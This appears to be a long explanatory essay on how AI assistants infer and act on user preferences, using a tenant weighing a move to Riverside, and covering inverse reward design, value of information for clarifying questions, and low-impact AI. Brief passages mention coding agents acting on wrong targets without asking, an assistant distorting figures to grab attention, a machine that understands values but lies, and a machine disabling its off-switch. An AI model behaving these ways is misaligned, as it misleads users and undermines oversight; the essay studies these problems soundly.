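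The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 per cent of the time. The questions were deliberately hard, since the researchers kept only those that five models got wrong without the conversation history. All 25 models chose the reply that matched the outdated preference in more than a quarter of their errors, the share expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so their difficulty wasn't finding the right passage. Adding one sentence that stated the change in preference improved their accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

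The test is slightly unfair to the models. A language model generated each new preference together with the event that caused it, and a sensible person who heard about the promotion might have guessed a different preference. Some histories contain later remarks that reveal the new preference. When a history doesn't, a good assistant might prefer to ask.

Dropping old preferences after every life event would also be a mistake. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six related preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5 per cent of 470 events changed preferences by the researchers' definition, which required two to five of the six ratings to move at least three points on a seven-point scale. Smaller changes were presumably more common, but most of what a person said last month is still a fair guide to what she wants now.

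How a system stores its records makes some difference. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes one user whose tastes in food changed over 20 tasks. A memory that kept revising a summary, removing spicy food and pork when they no longer applied, earned 0.18 more reward than one that searched her past records for relevant passages, though this result comes from only one user. In HorizonBench, a dedicated memory system only matched the full history, because the conversation about the life event never named the new preference, leaving nothing to store.

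### How she has already arranged her life

People seldom mention preferences that the world already satisfies. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed inferring such preferences from the surroundings. In their example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it should not break the vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

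Their algorithm turns this thought into a calculation. It considers all the paths Alice could have taken that would leave the room as the robot finds it. A candidate reward function θ makes some of these paths more likely than others, on the assumption that Alice usually but not always does what is best by her own standards. Adding up their probabilities shows how likely the present state *s*₀ would be if θ were her reward function:

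P(*s*₀ | θ) = sum of P(path | θ) over all paths that end in *s*₀

The algorithm looks for the θ that makes this probability highest and then adds it to the reward function she stated, with a weight to balance the two.

In small simulated rooms, the robot avoided the vase. When it found two apples in a basket and had no instructions, it inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more. It also learned to put a battery into a toy train, because one battery was missing and the train was still running. Methods that only penalised change failed that test when the instructions didn't mention the train, since using a battery is a change.

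The robot broke a vase that stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because an unbroken vase is evidence of care only if she had an opportunity to break it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided this vase because it considered starting points from which her shortest route would have gone through the vase.

The tenant's flat can be evidence in the same way. Suppose she has renewed the lease on a flat near her work four times, though cheaper ones were available farther out. If a tenant who minds travelling would renew nine times in ten and one who doesn't would renew half the time, four renewals favour the explanation that she minds travelling by about ten to one, while a single renewal favours it by less than two to one. But if she never looked at flats farther out, the renewals are no better evidence of her attitude to travelling than the distant vase was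 of Alice's attitude to vases.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge a deeper difficulty. This method tends to infer that the tenant likes her circumstances, whatever they are, but she may be asking about Riverside because she wants to change them. The researchers suggest separating the task someone was pursuing from the background conditions she wants to preserve, but they leave open how to do it. The method also misses good things that nobody arranged, such as, in their example, oxygen in the atmosphere. The tenant may likewise live on a quiet street that she never chose but would miss badly.

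All this took place in tiny worlds whose rules the robot already knew. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exhaustive list of pasts with learned models that work backwards from the present, and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot. This is an advance, but the history behind a tenant's lease is much messier than what led to a robot's posture.

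### What the instruction was written for

An instruction also reflects the circumstances in which a person gave it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a machine should treat a stated objective as evidence of what the person who wrote it wants, but only in the situations that person had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects the robot to encounter only grass and paths, so her reward function doesn't handle lava properly. If the robot meets lava and follows the reward function literally, it may drive straight across.

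Their remedy starts from a simple observation. None of the places Alice had in mind contained lava, so any value she gave it would have produced the same behaviour there. The value in her reward function is therefore no evidence of what she thinks about lava. They express this as a speaker model for objectives:

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how well the robot would do on average, judged by the true objective, if it followed the stated objective in the setting that objective's author had in mind. β measures how good she is at writing objectives. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible true objective. Objectives that would have led to the same behaviour in the original setting keep their relative probabilities, however much they differ in how they score lava.

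Suppose the tenant tells a program to watch the listings and pick the flat with the lowest rent. Every flat she has looked at so far is a short walk from her office. Then a flat in Riverside appears.

| What she wants | Best choice among flats near her office | What moving to Riverside is worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| Low rent | The cheapest | 200 |
| Low total outgoings | The cheapest | −60 |
| Money and time | The cheapest | −360 |

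Near her office, "lowest rent" was an equally good instruction for all three aims, so it doesn't change the probability of any of them. Her direct question about Riverside, by contrast, nearly tripled the probability that she cared about rent alone. Similarly, if advertised rent always matched the total bill near her office, but Riverside landlords add a service charge, the program can't tell whether she meant the advertised rent or the total bill.

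Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid called Lavaland. Alice designed a reward function that suited maps of 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The robot had to cross maps that were 5 per cent lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each square. A robot that inferred the range of possible objectives and planned cautiously entered the lava substantially less often than one that took the stated objective literally. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

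Planning cautiously here meant judging each option by its value under the worst plausible objective. That value has to be measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the advice. If the baseline is staying, moving to Riverside could be worth as little as −360, so the tenant should stay. If the baseline is moving, staying is worth −200, 60 or 360, and she should move because of the possible −200. The researchers found that Lavaland robots did best when they compared each option with what they would typically have met in the original setting, but doubted that this would be right everywhere. For the tenant, a sensible default is therefore to compare Riverside with the flats near her office.

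The rule also makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises, so it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as the lava. If none of the flats near the tenant's office had a garden, her program might reject one elsewhere that did, in case she hates gardening. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that it would be better to use this uncertainty to ask the person who wrote the objective questions. Collecting objectives from more than one setting can also reduce the uncertainty. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward function for each environment and combines them as evidence, which proved easier for the designers and gave better results. The tenant could give one instruction for flats near work and another for flats across the city.

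The method assumes that the system knows which situations the author had in mind, and that her mistakes are random. Neither assumption holds for the forgetful tenant. She names Riverside herself, so the system would wrongly conclude that she had considered the journey, and her mistakes always lean in the same direction.

### Barnett and the genie

A robot that drives into lava because nobody mentioned lava behaves like the genie in the old stories. Modern chatbots seldom make this kind of mistake. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should change the views of some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), particularly Yudkowsky and Soares.

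Barnett distinguishes a machine that understands human values from a function people can use to find out how good an outcome is. A machine might understand those values but lie about them or stay silent. MIRI's researchers had described the function as hard to obtain, and Soares once wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to providing the function, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. It also generally did what users meant, even when they worded their requests loosely.

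Those on MIRI's side usually reply that understanding what humans value was never the hard part for an AI. Soares says he remembers people arguing that of course an AI would work this out, but "the hard bit is in making it care". Yudkowsky makes the same point in his later note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

Barnett accepts that GPT-4's answers don't prove that it cares about anything. He claims that MIRI had worried about two problems and that one of them now looks easier. A 2017 talk by Soares gives him some support. Soares called the enchanted broom that floods the room "pretty realistic" for a depiction of AI, and the broom's problem is a badly specified goal. A year after the post, Barnett agreed with a reviewer that it was "important but not well executed". He also restated his main point, that around 2015 many people expected a general AI to pursue a flawed goal rigidly and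 literally, whereas language models usually act on what people intend.

In that form, his argument covers behaviour as well as understanding, so replying that a system must also act on wishes doesn't fully answer it. For everyday requests, current systems do act on them. A language model can also consider the whole context at every step, whereas a person at the end of a telephone line is slow and knows little of the situation. A possible objection is that telephones also give any machine access to human judgement and didn't solve alignment, but that comparison understates what has changed.

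A better objection is that an ordinary person's judgement fails in a very wide search, much as a badly worded wish does, because the search turns up options that the person would overrate. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and points out that the 2007 essay on wishes required only the judgements a person's own brain would make. He seems right about the essay, but the objection still holds because it depends on the number of options, not on what the essay required.

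The experiments on everyday assistants support Barnett more than his critics. The models that Yang and colleagues tested surely contained the fact that travellers may need visas, and o1-preview could recall a preference from 300 exchanges earlier, yet in both cases the models often failed to use the information. This gap between knowing and acting is mild, since a one-sentence reminder nearly closed it for o1-preview. But MIRI's researchers fear a machine with its own aims, which no reminder would correct, and tests on restaurant recommendations can't measure how likely that is.

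Barnett's standard is agreement with the judgements of ordinary people. That is enough in the case of the mother in the fire, because nearly everyone would want her out alive and unhurt. But ordinary people disagree about commuting, so a model could match their judgements perfectly and still be unable to predict whether this tenant values an hour a day more than 140 a month.

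## Decide whether to ask back, and what to ask

The system could ask the tenant whether an hour a day is worth 140 a month to her, and she can probably say. But every question takes up her time, and someone who wants a figure for a budget doesn't want to answer a series of questions first. Decision theorists worked out a rule for this in the 1960s. The system should ask when the *value of information*, meaning how much learning the answer before deciding would improve the expected outcome, outweighs the burden of answering.

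### What an answer would be worth

Suppose the system has to recommend either moving to Riverside or staying, and the tenant will follow its advice. Staying has a value of 0. The system uses the probabilities it inferred earlier from her question about rent.

| Aim | Probability | Monthly value of moving | Best advice | Monthly value of that advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent alone | 0.28 | 200 | Move | 200 |
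| Total outgoings | 0.62 | −60 | Stay | 0 |
| Money and time | 0.10 | −360 | Stay | 0 |

Averaged over the three aims, moving is worth about −19 a month (calculated before rounding the probabilities). A system that cannot ask should therefore say "stay", which is worth 0. If it knew her aim first, it would tell her to move only if she cared about rent alone. That would be worth 200 with probability 0.28, or about 55 a month on average, so asking about her aim is worth at most 55 a month.

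Now suppose she has mentioned that she wants to spend less each month overall, and the probabilities become 0.025, 0.95 and 0.025. Knowing her aim is then worth only 0.025 × 200 = 5. The system still can't be sure what she wants, but her answer would rarely change its advice.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the calculation for any question *q* as follows:

Value of *q* = sum over answers of P(answer) × V(beliefs after that answer) − V(present beliefs)

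V is the expected utility of the best action under a set of beliefs. The system subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each possible question. It asks the question with the highest positive result, repeats this until no result is positive, and then acts.

Leaving aside the time and effort it takes, a question never has negative value if the system updates its beliefs correctly, since the system can always ignore the answer. That time and effort is therefore the only reason not to ask, and it is small when someone is choosing a flat. An answer worth only 5 a month to the tenant is worth 60 over a year's lease, and most people would answer a short question for that. But there may be dozens of such facts about the tenant, and she would probably close the window long before the system had asked about them all.

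Whether to ask another question depends on the stakes as much as on the uncertainty. Dong and colleagues had language models play a guessing game about animals, where a correct answer scored 1 point, and diagnose illnesses from real conversations between doctors and patients, where it scored 10. Each question deducted the same amount in both tasks, but their system kept asking for longer about the illnesses. Across different tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the system scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing and score 0, but the system asked anyway and scored −0.96, presumably because it overestimated how much the answers would help.

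### Choosing between questions

The figure of 55 applies to a single question that reveals everything relevant about her aim, but most questions reveal only part of it. This table compares three questions the system could ask, using the first set of probabilities and assuming honest, accurate answers. A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

| Question | Information gained | Monthly value |
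|---|---|---|
| Is the rent all you care about here? | 0.85 bits | 55 |
| Are you going purely by your total outgoings? | 0.96 bits | 18 |
| Does travelling time matter to you? | 0.48 bits | 18 |

The question about total outgoings gives the most information because it comes closest to splitting tenants evenly. But if she says no, she could be the tenant who gains 200 by moving or the one who loses 360. The system would then recommend moving and be badly wrong more than a quarter of the time. The question about rent is worth three times as much because it separates the tenants who should move from those who should stay.

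Many systems nevertheless choose questions by how much information they provide. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions. One language model played the user, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.49 when it answered at once and 0.62 when it saw the correct answer and only had to reword it. Choosing questions by their value raised its score to 0.54 with two questions and 0.55 with between five and six. Choosing them by information gain never raised it above 0.54, even with nine questions. These differences are small, and most of the benefit came from the first two questions.

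The same researchers also tested their method on household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone with unstated preferences like non-dairy milk. When it had examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, about six percentage points more than a system that always asked. Without the examples, it satisfied roughly the same share as that system while asking an eleventh as many questions.

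Their method looks only one question ahead, which they acknowledge is short-sighted. Suppose, as before, that half of tenants don't mind the extra hour and the other half would pay 300 a month to avoid it. Independently, one in four has a sister in Riverside whose company is worth 200 a month. Only a tenant who has the sister and doesn't mind the journey gains from moving, by 140 a month. If the system learns only that she has the sister, or only that she doesn't mind the journey, moving still loses her 10 a month on average. Asking both questions is worth 17.50 a month on average, but a system that evaluates them one at a time would ask neither, because neither answer alone would justify moving.

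### Her words and her aims

Some clarifying questions only establish what a request means. The system may need to ask "Do you mean the Riverside district or Riverside Road?" to look up the right rent, but the answer leaves all three aims as likely as before. To learn which aim she has, the system has to ask what she wants the figure for, or what else matters to her in choosing a flat.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, separate ambiguity, where a request has several possible meanings, from underspecification, where a fact is missing and no answer is possible without it. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many she has now. The right response is to ask how many she started with. The researchers gave models problems that each lacked one fact and asked them to pick the right question from a list. The leading models of the time scored over 80 per cent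 on school mathematics but under 50 per cent on logic and planning. They often chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when nothing was missing. Newer models may do much better.

The tenant's question has a clear meaning, and the system has every fact it needs to say 200, so the question is neither ambiguous nor underspecified in this sense. A system that asks only when it cannot answer would never ask her anything. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to covering her case. Its prompt makes a model rate how likely it is that the user has an unstated preference, and the model must ask if the rating passes a threshold. But a goal with exactly one correct solution gets the lowest rating, and "What will moving to Riverside do to my rent?" looks like one. The prompt would work better for her if it had the model consider the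 decision the answer might affect.

Questions about aims also lose their value sooner than questions about details. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at different points in long tasks. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10 per cent of the work, while clarifying the inputs remained useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, any clarification left the agents doing worse than if they had never asked. An agent searching for flats for the tenant should therefore find out early that she needs to be home by six, but it can ask later which day she wants to collect the keys.

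### What librarians ask

Librarians have long asked back, in a conversation they call a reference interview. As Taylor observed, the question someone brings to the desk may be a compromise. Le Moyne College Library's *Reference Interview*, a guide for library staff, gives the example of someone who asks about citation styles. A staff member might reply, "What kind of information on citation styles are you looking for?" One person may need only the style guide, while another wants help formatting a list of references. The guide recommends starting with paraphrasing and open questions, then asking specific questions to settle details.

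Library staff still often skip the interview. Librarians usually cite the Canadian Library Visit study's estimate that this happens about half the time. *Voices from the Other Side*, a study of library users across New Zealand, had very similar findings. Its foreword describes staff who start typing into the online catalogue instead of interviewing, and points out that people don't ask at all when the person at the desk looks bored or unapproachable. A system that made users feel foolish for asking a narrow question could also keep them from asking.

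Clarifying questions seem to help. In live-chat services, librarians who ask them answer factual questions more accurately. Librarians tend to ask before they start searching, but users volunteer more about what they need once the search is under way, perhaps because the first results remind them of it. Whether a question is open or closed may matter less than the guides suggest. In transcripts from one American university's chat service, open questions did not correlate with successful interviews.

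Users of that service were mostly satisfied, so satisfaction is a poor test of whether the librarian should have asked. The tenant is also satisfied when she hears that her rent will fall by 200, but she may not be once she has to pay for a bus pass.

In *The Performance of Professionals and Nonprofessionals in the Reference Interview*, Halldorsson and Murfin separated two interview skills. They put 25 sets of questions to the staff of two university reference desks, one run by professional librarians and the other by nonprofessionals. Some questions were indirect, so staff had to probe to find out what the person wanted. Others contained false information that staff had to notice and correct. Similarly, the tenant may not have mentioned that she is deciding whether to move, or she may wrongly believe that Riverside has a direct train to her office. Asking about her aim would reveal that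 she is deciding whether to move, but it might not reveal her mistake about the train.

### How ratings of single replies discourage questions

People who rate a chatbot's replies to train it usually see a conversation and rank several possible next replies without seeing what happens afterwards. If a hundred tenants saw the replies "Stay where you are" and "Is the rent all you care about here?", the advice would be right for 72 of them on the first set of probabilities, and the question would not yet have helped anyone. A rater who judges only the reply therefore has good reason to prefer the advice, even though the question would have led to the right advice for all hundred one turn later.

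Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that chatbots often assumed one meaning of an ambiguous request because their replies had been rated without regard to what happened next in the conversation. When a user's question involved "football", for example, both GPT-4 and Gemini assumed which sport the user meant. The researchers instead rated a clarifying question by its outcome. A simulated user answers the question, the model gives its final answer, and the question is rated well if that answer is the one the user wanted. If asking and answering directly do equally well, the direct answer is rated higher, which discourages needless questions.

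They tested the method on 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which rise when a system gives the answers that different users expected and fall when it gives others.

| How the system responds | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after training on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
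| Asks, with further training on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, with further training on later outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ratings of single replies helped Llama 2 but did little for Gemma and slightly hurt Llama 3. Judging questions by their outcomes helped all three. This is good evidence that single ratings are a poor guide to which question to ask, but weaker evidence that they discourage asking, because every system in the last three rows had to ask something. Asking also improved the scores on unambiguous questions, which is a little suspicious. The simulated user knew the right answer, and although the researchers removed replies that contained it, some of the remaining replies may have hinted at it.

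Learning when to ask proved harder than learning what to ask. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that could either ask or answer. With Llama 2, its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for random choices that asked equally often. It was better at identifying when a direct answer would be enough, scoring 61.9 per cent compared with 55.4 per cent.

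*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to help with documents, code and mathematics by simulating several more turns after each possible reply and scoring the whole conversation. The score rises with success at the task and with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is, and falls as the conversation gets longer. The best version solved 16.5 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 11 per cent for the original model and 12.5 per cent for a model prompted to ask follow-up questions. It also wrote about 30 per cent less text per conversation.

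On documents, the interactivity rating of Wu and colleagues' model rose from 46 to 92, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the training had rewarded a similar rating. A study with 201 people gives better evidence. They were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and spent 10.4 per cent less time when they wrote documents with this model than with models that had no such training.

### Agents that guess

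An agent that acts for someone can do more damage by guessing than a chatbot can. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five configurations of widely used coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 69 groups of tasks in running and deploying software. It varied how clearly the instructions stated the user's intent, how clearly they identified what to act on, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents mostly acted on the wrong target when the instructions left the target unclear. Cues about possible damage only weakly affected their behaviour. An agent following the value-of-information rule would have asked much more readily as the possible damage grew.

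*CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. Its method first looks widely for possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change what the program does. This is much like the test for the tenant, where a question is worth asking only if some answer would change the advice. With at most five questions allowed, the method had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones for all four agents tested, which used recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

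Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini above its low setting did not fix the problem for Nguyen-Hien and colleagues either. The model asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. They think the model used the extra reasoning mostly to compose a better answer and little of it to decide whether to ask. *UserBench* (2025), which has agents work with simulated users, describes a similar pattern. The agents seem helpful because they respond quickly, but they often miss what the user wants.

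Newer tests try to identify where this goes wrong. *ClarEval* (2026) rewrites clear coding problems to make them ambiguous, then scores how efficiently an agent asks questions and whether it works out the intent. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent can ask a simulated client unlimited questions before building the software. It must then answer questions about the client's requirements without asking anything more, while separate tests check the software. This distinguishes an agent that never learned what the client wanted from one that learned it but built something else. A similar test for the tenant's system would show whether it never asked about the commute or asked and ignored her answer.

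### Needless, leading and unanswerable questions

The simplest way to get a model to ask more questions is to tell it to, but this can produce unnecessary ones. Wu and colleagues found that the model with the follow-up prompt sometimes asked for clarification when the request was already clear. If a tenant has written "I've already worked out the commute", another question about buses is useless and suggests that the system missed what she wrote. Irritation probably also builds up, so that the tenth question bothers her more than the first. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same penalty, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They add that questions can intrude on privacy, as when the tenant may not want to explain why she has to be home by six.

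The system also doesn't need to ask if she would correct its mistake anyway. If it says "stay" and she replies that her sister lives in Riverside, it has learned about the sister without asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included such corrections in their calculation. When simulated users could correct an answer, their system needed only two to four questions and corrections in total, and its answers were at least as good as before. The other methods they compared needed more questions and corrections than before. But this works only for mistakes that the user can see and still undo, and the forgetful tenant may not notice hers until she has signed a lease.

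Leading questions are worse than needless ones because the answers may mislead the system. "You wouldn't want an extra hour's travelling, would you?" encourages every tenant to say no. If they all say no regardless of what they care about, the answer provides no information about their preferences, but a system that ignores the effect of its own wording will treat it as strong evidence that a tenant minds the journey.

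*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), an early study, checked whether a model's questions had shifted what people wanted. Its 388 participants spent five minutes conveying their preferences about which articles to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 questioned some of them, using yes-or-no questions, open questions or specific cases to judge. Others wrote a paragraph about what they wanted or, for the articles, labelled examples. The people GPT-4 had questioned later made much the same choices overall as those who had written a paragraph. This suggests that the questions didn't shift preferences much on average, though shifts in individual people could have cancelled out.

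The study mainly measured how well GPT-4 could then predict each person's choices. In most comparisons, GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs participants wrote, and participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, though the study was too small to establish the difference on the ethics of stealing bread. Open questions did especially well for recommending articles. The best question format probably depends on what the system is trying to find out.

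Some people could not state their own rule correctly. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Similarly, a tenant could sincerely say that only rent matters, then turn down a cheap flat because of the commute.

Wrong answers make a question less valuable. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a simple version of the rule for a choice between two options where every mistake is equally bad. The system should ask when the chance of a mistake without asking is greater than the burden of the question plus the chance that the answer is wrong. Suppose a question is as bad as a 5 per cent chance of a mistake, and 10 per cent of answers are wrong, which adds up to 15 per cent. On the first set of probabilities, "stay" is wrong for 28 per cent of tenants, so the system should ask. On the second set, "stay" is wrong for only 2.5 per cent, so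 it should not.

*CAPTURE* has to assume that answers are equally likely to be wrong in either direction, which isn't true of the forgetful tenant. She hasn't thought of the bus fares, so she says she cares only about rent. A tenant who really does care only about rent has no similar reason to deny it. If half the tenants who care about more than rent made her mistake, the question about rent would be worth 18 a month, down from 55. If three-quarters did, it would be worth nothing, and a system that acted on every yes would do harm on average.

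The best remedy is to give her something concrete to judge, much as GPT-4 did when it asked people about specific cases. Few people could say what an hour a day is worth to them per month. If her sister lives in Riverside, the system could ask, "Would you take an extra hour's travel a day to be 140 a month better off, with everything else the same?" The advice she gets depends on that comparison. If she has forgotten the fares, the system can first tell her that commuting would cost 260 more, which may make the question unnecessary.

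## Choose which effects to report

Once the system has told the tenant about the 260, it isn't obvious what else it should mention. Moving to Riverside would also change her doctor, her council tax, the pollen count outside her window and the number on her electricity meter. Listing every effect would make the figures she needs hard to find, which is also the problem with Karnofsky's program that prints its whole prediction. The system therefore has to choose which effects to report.

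### What one more fact is worth

When the system asks a question, it learns something before it advises. When it reports a fact, the tenant learns something before she decides, and much the same calculation applies. The value of reporting a fact is the expected improvement in her decision, minus the attention it costs her:

Value of a fact = average utility of what she does after hearing it − average utility of what she would do otherwise − cost of her attention

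The averages are over her possible aims. The system uses her own beliefs, including mistaken ones, to predict what she will do, and its own forecast to estimate how well that will turn out for her.

Suppose the tenant knows her own aim, expects no change in her travel unless someone tells her otherwise, and will stay where she is if she hears nothing. As before, the probabilities are 0.28 that she cares about rent alone, 0.62 for total outgoings, and 0.10 for money and time. Leaving attention aside for now, the possible answers compare like this:

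| What the system reports | Which tenants move | Average monthly value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 |
| Rent | All | −19 |
| Rent and travel time | Those who care about rent alone or total outgoings | 18 |
| Rent and commuting costs | Those who care about rent alone | 55 |
| Rent, commuting costs and travel time | Those who care about rent alone | 55 |

Adding the commuting cost to the rent figure raises the average from −19 to 55, so including it is worth about 74 a month. Also including the travel time adds nothing, because a tenant who values her time has already decided to stay for financial reasons.

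The system could also gain at most 55 by asking about her aim. Reporting one extra figure does as much good as a perfect answer because the tenant applies her own aim to the figures, so the system doesn't need to know it. This is a strong reason to give her information before asking her questions, at least when she knows what she wants.

If commuting costs rose by only 150, a tenant who cares about total outgoings would gain 50 by moving, and the commuting cost would no longer change anyone's decision. But a tenant who values the hour at 300 would move to gain the 50 and end up 250 worse off. Reporting the travel time prevents this loss, which is worth about 26 a month on average. The value may be a little lower, since a tenant who hears that her fares will rise might guess that the journey is longer.

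The hour is the same length in both cases, so we can't judge its importance from its length alone. *Revelation Control* (2026) makes the general point that information can help predict what will happen and still not help with the choice at hand.

A fact's value also depends on what else is in the answer. In the original case, the travel time alone is worth 37 and the commuting cost alone is worth 74, but the two together are worth only 74. Two facts can also be worth more together than separately, as with the questions about her sister and the journey. If commuting and heating each cost 120 more in Riverside, neither increase alone outweighs the 200 saved on rent, so reporting just one would not change anyone's decision. Reporting both is worth 60 a month. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) describes both patterns.

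The −19 for a true answer is consistent with the rule that the answer to a question never has negative value. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that this rule holds for any information, but the rule assumes correct updating and measures value by the person's own beliefs. The tenant is certain that her travel won't change, so by her beliefs the rent figure has gained her 200 a month. The system's forecast accounts for the commute, and by that forecast the same figure loses her money on average.

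It is harder to put a monetary value on attention. Suppose each extra fact bothers her as much as losing 1 a month. In the original case, the system should then mention the commuting cost and skip the travel time. It should also skip the beehives next door if only one tenant in a thousand is allergic to stings and would pay 300 a month to avoid them, because the warning is worth an average of 0.30 a month, which is less than 1. An allergic tenant would badly want that warning, which is a good reason for the system to use what she has said before as well as the averages.

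Relevance theory, an account of how people communicate, includes the same trade-off between effect and effort. According to *Conversational Implicatures* (2025), its founders hold that people can achieve relevance without calculating it. This fits the friend who mentions the commute without deliberating.

A well-meaning informer may even have reason to distort the facts when attention is scarce. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models an informer whose reader finds information hard to process and may ignore some of it. Telling the reader everything is not the best policy in this model. In the paper's main example, the best policy when processing takes moderate effort is to distort, by playing things down at the lower end of that range and exaggerating at the higher end. An assistant that overstated the fares so that a hurried tenant would notice them would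 be doing something similar, and she would be right to resent it.

### Armstrong's yellow light

These calculations began with a short list of effects that somebody had already picked. A neutral standard for picking them, such as choosing the biggest changes, may not prioritize what the person cares about most. For example, the tenant's walk to her polling station could become ten times longer while her journey to work only doubles, but few tenants would want to hear about the polling station first.

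Stuart Armstrong made a similar argument about machines that act. Some researchers hoped to make such machines safe by designing them to have *low impact*, that is, to do their task and otherwise change the world as little as possible. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, he argues that low impact is undefined until someone says which changes matter.

Armstrong imagines a supposedly low-impact AI with only four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, red or blue light. The fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war, and the designers can't remember which. Starting a war is obviously not low impact, but a utility function could assign an enormous loss to any yellow light in that room during that hour. By that standard, the war is the low-impact choice and the yellow light is the catastrophe. Armstrong calls this utility function stupid,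 but an AI that had to be low impact by every possible utility function would have to take it into account.

The same difficulty arises with less contrived examples. Researchers often test whether a robot avoids breaking a vase, but a robot that walks past the vase still permanently alters the air currents in the room. Nothing in physics makes the vase more important than the air. Every action is irreversible in some respect, and its consequences spread indefinitely. So someone has to decide which features of the world are important and how much change to them counts as small.

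Almost everyone would tell a robot not to smash vases needlessly and not to worry about air currents, even though people disagree deeply about morality. A definition of what matters for low impact can therefore be much simpler than a full account of human values.

A commenter objected that programmers often get good results on problems that can't be solved in general, and that a capable AI would probably never treat hating yellow lights as a reasonable goal. Armstrong replied that this was his point, because somebody still has to define "reasonable". The commenter thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome without a formal definition, though not to within one chance in a billion. Armstrong thinks the definition is essential and much harder than the rest of the problem. He says he bases this view mainly on his many failures, and he hopes he is wrong.

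His argument applies well to the tenant's question. Some tenants value an hour a day at 300 a month and others at nothing, but most would agree that the system should mention a longer journey and not the electricity meter. The system therefore needs to know less about her values to choose what to report than to choose a flat for her.

### Penalties that do without values

*Attainable utility preservation* goes furthest to avoid defining what matters. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the observation that damage usually interferes with many goals at once. Spilt paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. A machine that protects its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will therefore probably also protect its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody has told it what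 that is.

The designers give the machine its task and a set of extra goals, which can be random. For each possible action, it pays a penalty:

Penalty = λ × (sum over the extra goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|) ÷ (sum of Q(doing nothing))

Q measures how well the machine could achieve an extra goal after that action, and λ sets how cautious it is. Suppose a robot could score 10 on each of two extra goals after doing nothing, but wedging a crate in a corner would cut one of those scores to 4. The penalty is then λ × 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3λ. The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses because designers also want to discourage a machine from disabling its own off-switch, which would make it better able to achieve almost any goal.

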